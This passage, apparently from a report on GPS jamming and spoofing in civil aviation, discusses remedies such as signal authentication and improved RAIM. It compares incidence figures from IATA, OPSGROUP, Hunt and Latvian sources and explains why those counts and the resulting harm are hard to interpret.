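Crews and controllers also need practice in methods they now seldom use. Franklin (2026) adds in *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing*, written for the European aviation regulator, that crews may not know at first whether the fault is in their own aircraft or affects everyone nearby. Reports from other crews can settle this, but aircraft in range of one transmitter will all report the same false position, so their agreement confirms the interference but not where any of them is.

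A more lasting remedy would be for receivers to verify that a signal came from a real satellite. Moore calls for authentication of navigation and timing data, along with tougher receivers and antennas that can suppress signals from the direction of a jammer. Authentication would stop a transmitter from fabricating satellite signals, but it would not stop jamming or, as noted for self-driving cars, the replay of recorded signals.

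A spoofer has more signals to forge when a receiver uses more satellite systems and frequencies. OPSGROUP expects this to help only briefly, until spoofers change their equipment's settings. That change does shorten a transmitter's range, because it spreads the power over more signals.

Moore also asks for better integrity monitoring, such as RAIM. RAIM that uses only satellite signals would still accept a complete and consistent forgery, so a useful improvement has to add other evidence. *Coordinated Position Falsification Attacks and Countermeasures for Location-Based Services* (2025) extends RAIM with data from onboard sensors and signals from ground infrastructure. In its experiments, which tested a research system for location services rather than aircraft, detection accuracy improved by at most 62% over the methods it was compared with.

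### How often it happens

Nobody has a complete count of GPS interference. IATA collects data recorded automatically on board aircraft, which show how often receivers lose the GPS signal. It also collects incident reports, which IATA (2026) summarizes in its announcement of the 2025 safety report. OPSGROUP bases its estimates on ADS-B broadcasts, which reveal a receiver's false position to anyone listening. Hunt cites a more recent estimate by Benoit Figuet, whose company tracks interference. The Latvian news site bb.lv reports counts by Latvia's air navigation service in *В Латвии сообщили о сотнях GPS-помех в небе* (2026).

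| Source | What it counts | Figures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IATA, onboard data | GPS signal losses per 1,000 flights | 39.9 in 2023, 56.1 in 2024, 57.1 in 2025 (provisional) |
| IATA, incident reports | Change from 2023 to 2025 | Jamming up 67%, spoofing up 193% |
| OPSGROUP | Spoofed flights per day, estimated | 300 in January 2024, about 1,500 in August 2024 |
| Hunt | Flights affected by GPS interference per day, estimated | About 900 in 2026 |
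| bb.lv | Cases of interference in Latvian airspace | 26 in 2022, 342 in 2023, 820 in 2024, 1,276 in 2025 |

All the series that run to 2025 show an increase, but they measure different things. The rate of signal loss rose by 43% from 2023 to 2025, while spoofing reports nearly tripled. These figures are compatible because a spoofed receiver may never lose its signal. IATA is still developing a way to identify spoofing in its onboard data, so its largest and most consistent dataset does not yet measure spoofing, the problem RAIM cannot solve.

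The two daily estimates are not independent, since Figuet's company and university also supplied OPSGROUP's data. They are also not evidence of a fall from 1,500 to 900, because the first figure counts spoofing and the second counts interference in general. CANSO cites OPSGROUP's report for more than 3,000 incidents a day in August 2024, over twice the report's own figure for spoofed flights, perhaps because CANSO includes jamming. OPSGROUP calls the rise from 300 to 1,500 a 500% increase, but it is 400%.

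Percentages and raw counts are hard to interpret without the number of flights. IATA's announcement gives no totals for its incident reports, so the 193% rise could be from a large or small base. Latvia's count for the first four months of 2026 fell 5% from a year earlier, to 379, which could reflect less interference, fewer flights or less reporting. CANSO lists reduced reporting among the effects of heavy workload on pilots, so a count based on reports can fall as crews get used to the problem.

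Voluntary reports may miss most cases of GPS spoofing. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* says a regional report by the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, counted 10,497 spoofing reports between January 2023 and September 2024. OPSGROUP estimated 41,000 spoofed flights worldwide in a single month of that period, nearly four times as many. The comparison is rough because the regions differ, and the article is a weak source that wrongly credits OPSGROUP's study to ICAO. But differences in coverage alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

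Even OPSGROUP's estimate leaves out an unknown number of cases. It relies on algorithms that search the broadcasts for falsified positions, and OPSGROUP acknowledges that the true total could be significantly higher. These algorithms can detect a hundred aircraft that all seem to be at Beirut airport much more easily than one that is two kilometres off course, so the spoofing most likely to deceive a crew is also the most likely to be missed.

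The harm is even harder to measure. IATA's announcement covers 51 accidents in 2025 and does not attribute any of them to satellite interference. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because only 63% of the investigations from 2019 to 2023 led to a report that met international obligations. Spoofing would also rarely be the only cause of an accident. In the April 2024 incident, a false position would have had to pass the receiver's check and reach the warning system, and the crew then climbed far above the published altitude before telling the controller. A better receiver, a warning system that did not use GPS or a different response by the crew might each have prevented the deviation. A count of incidents cannot show how much the receiver, the warning system and the crew's response each contributed.
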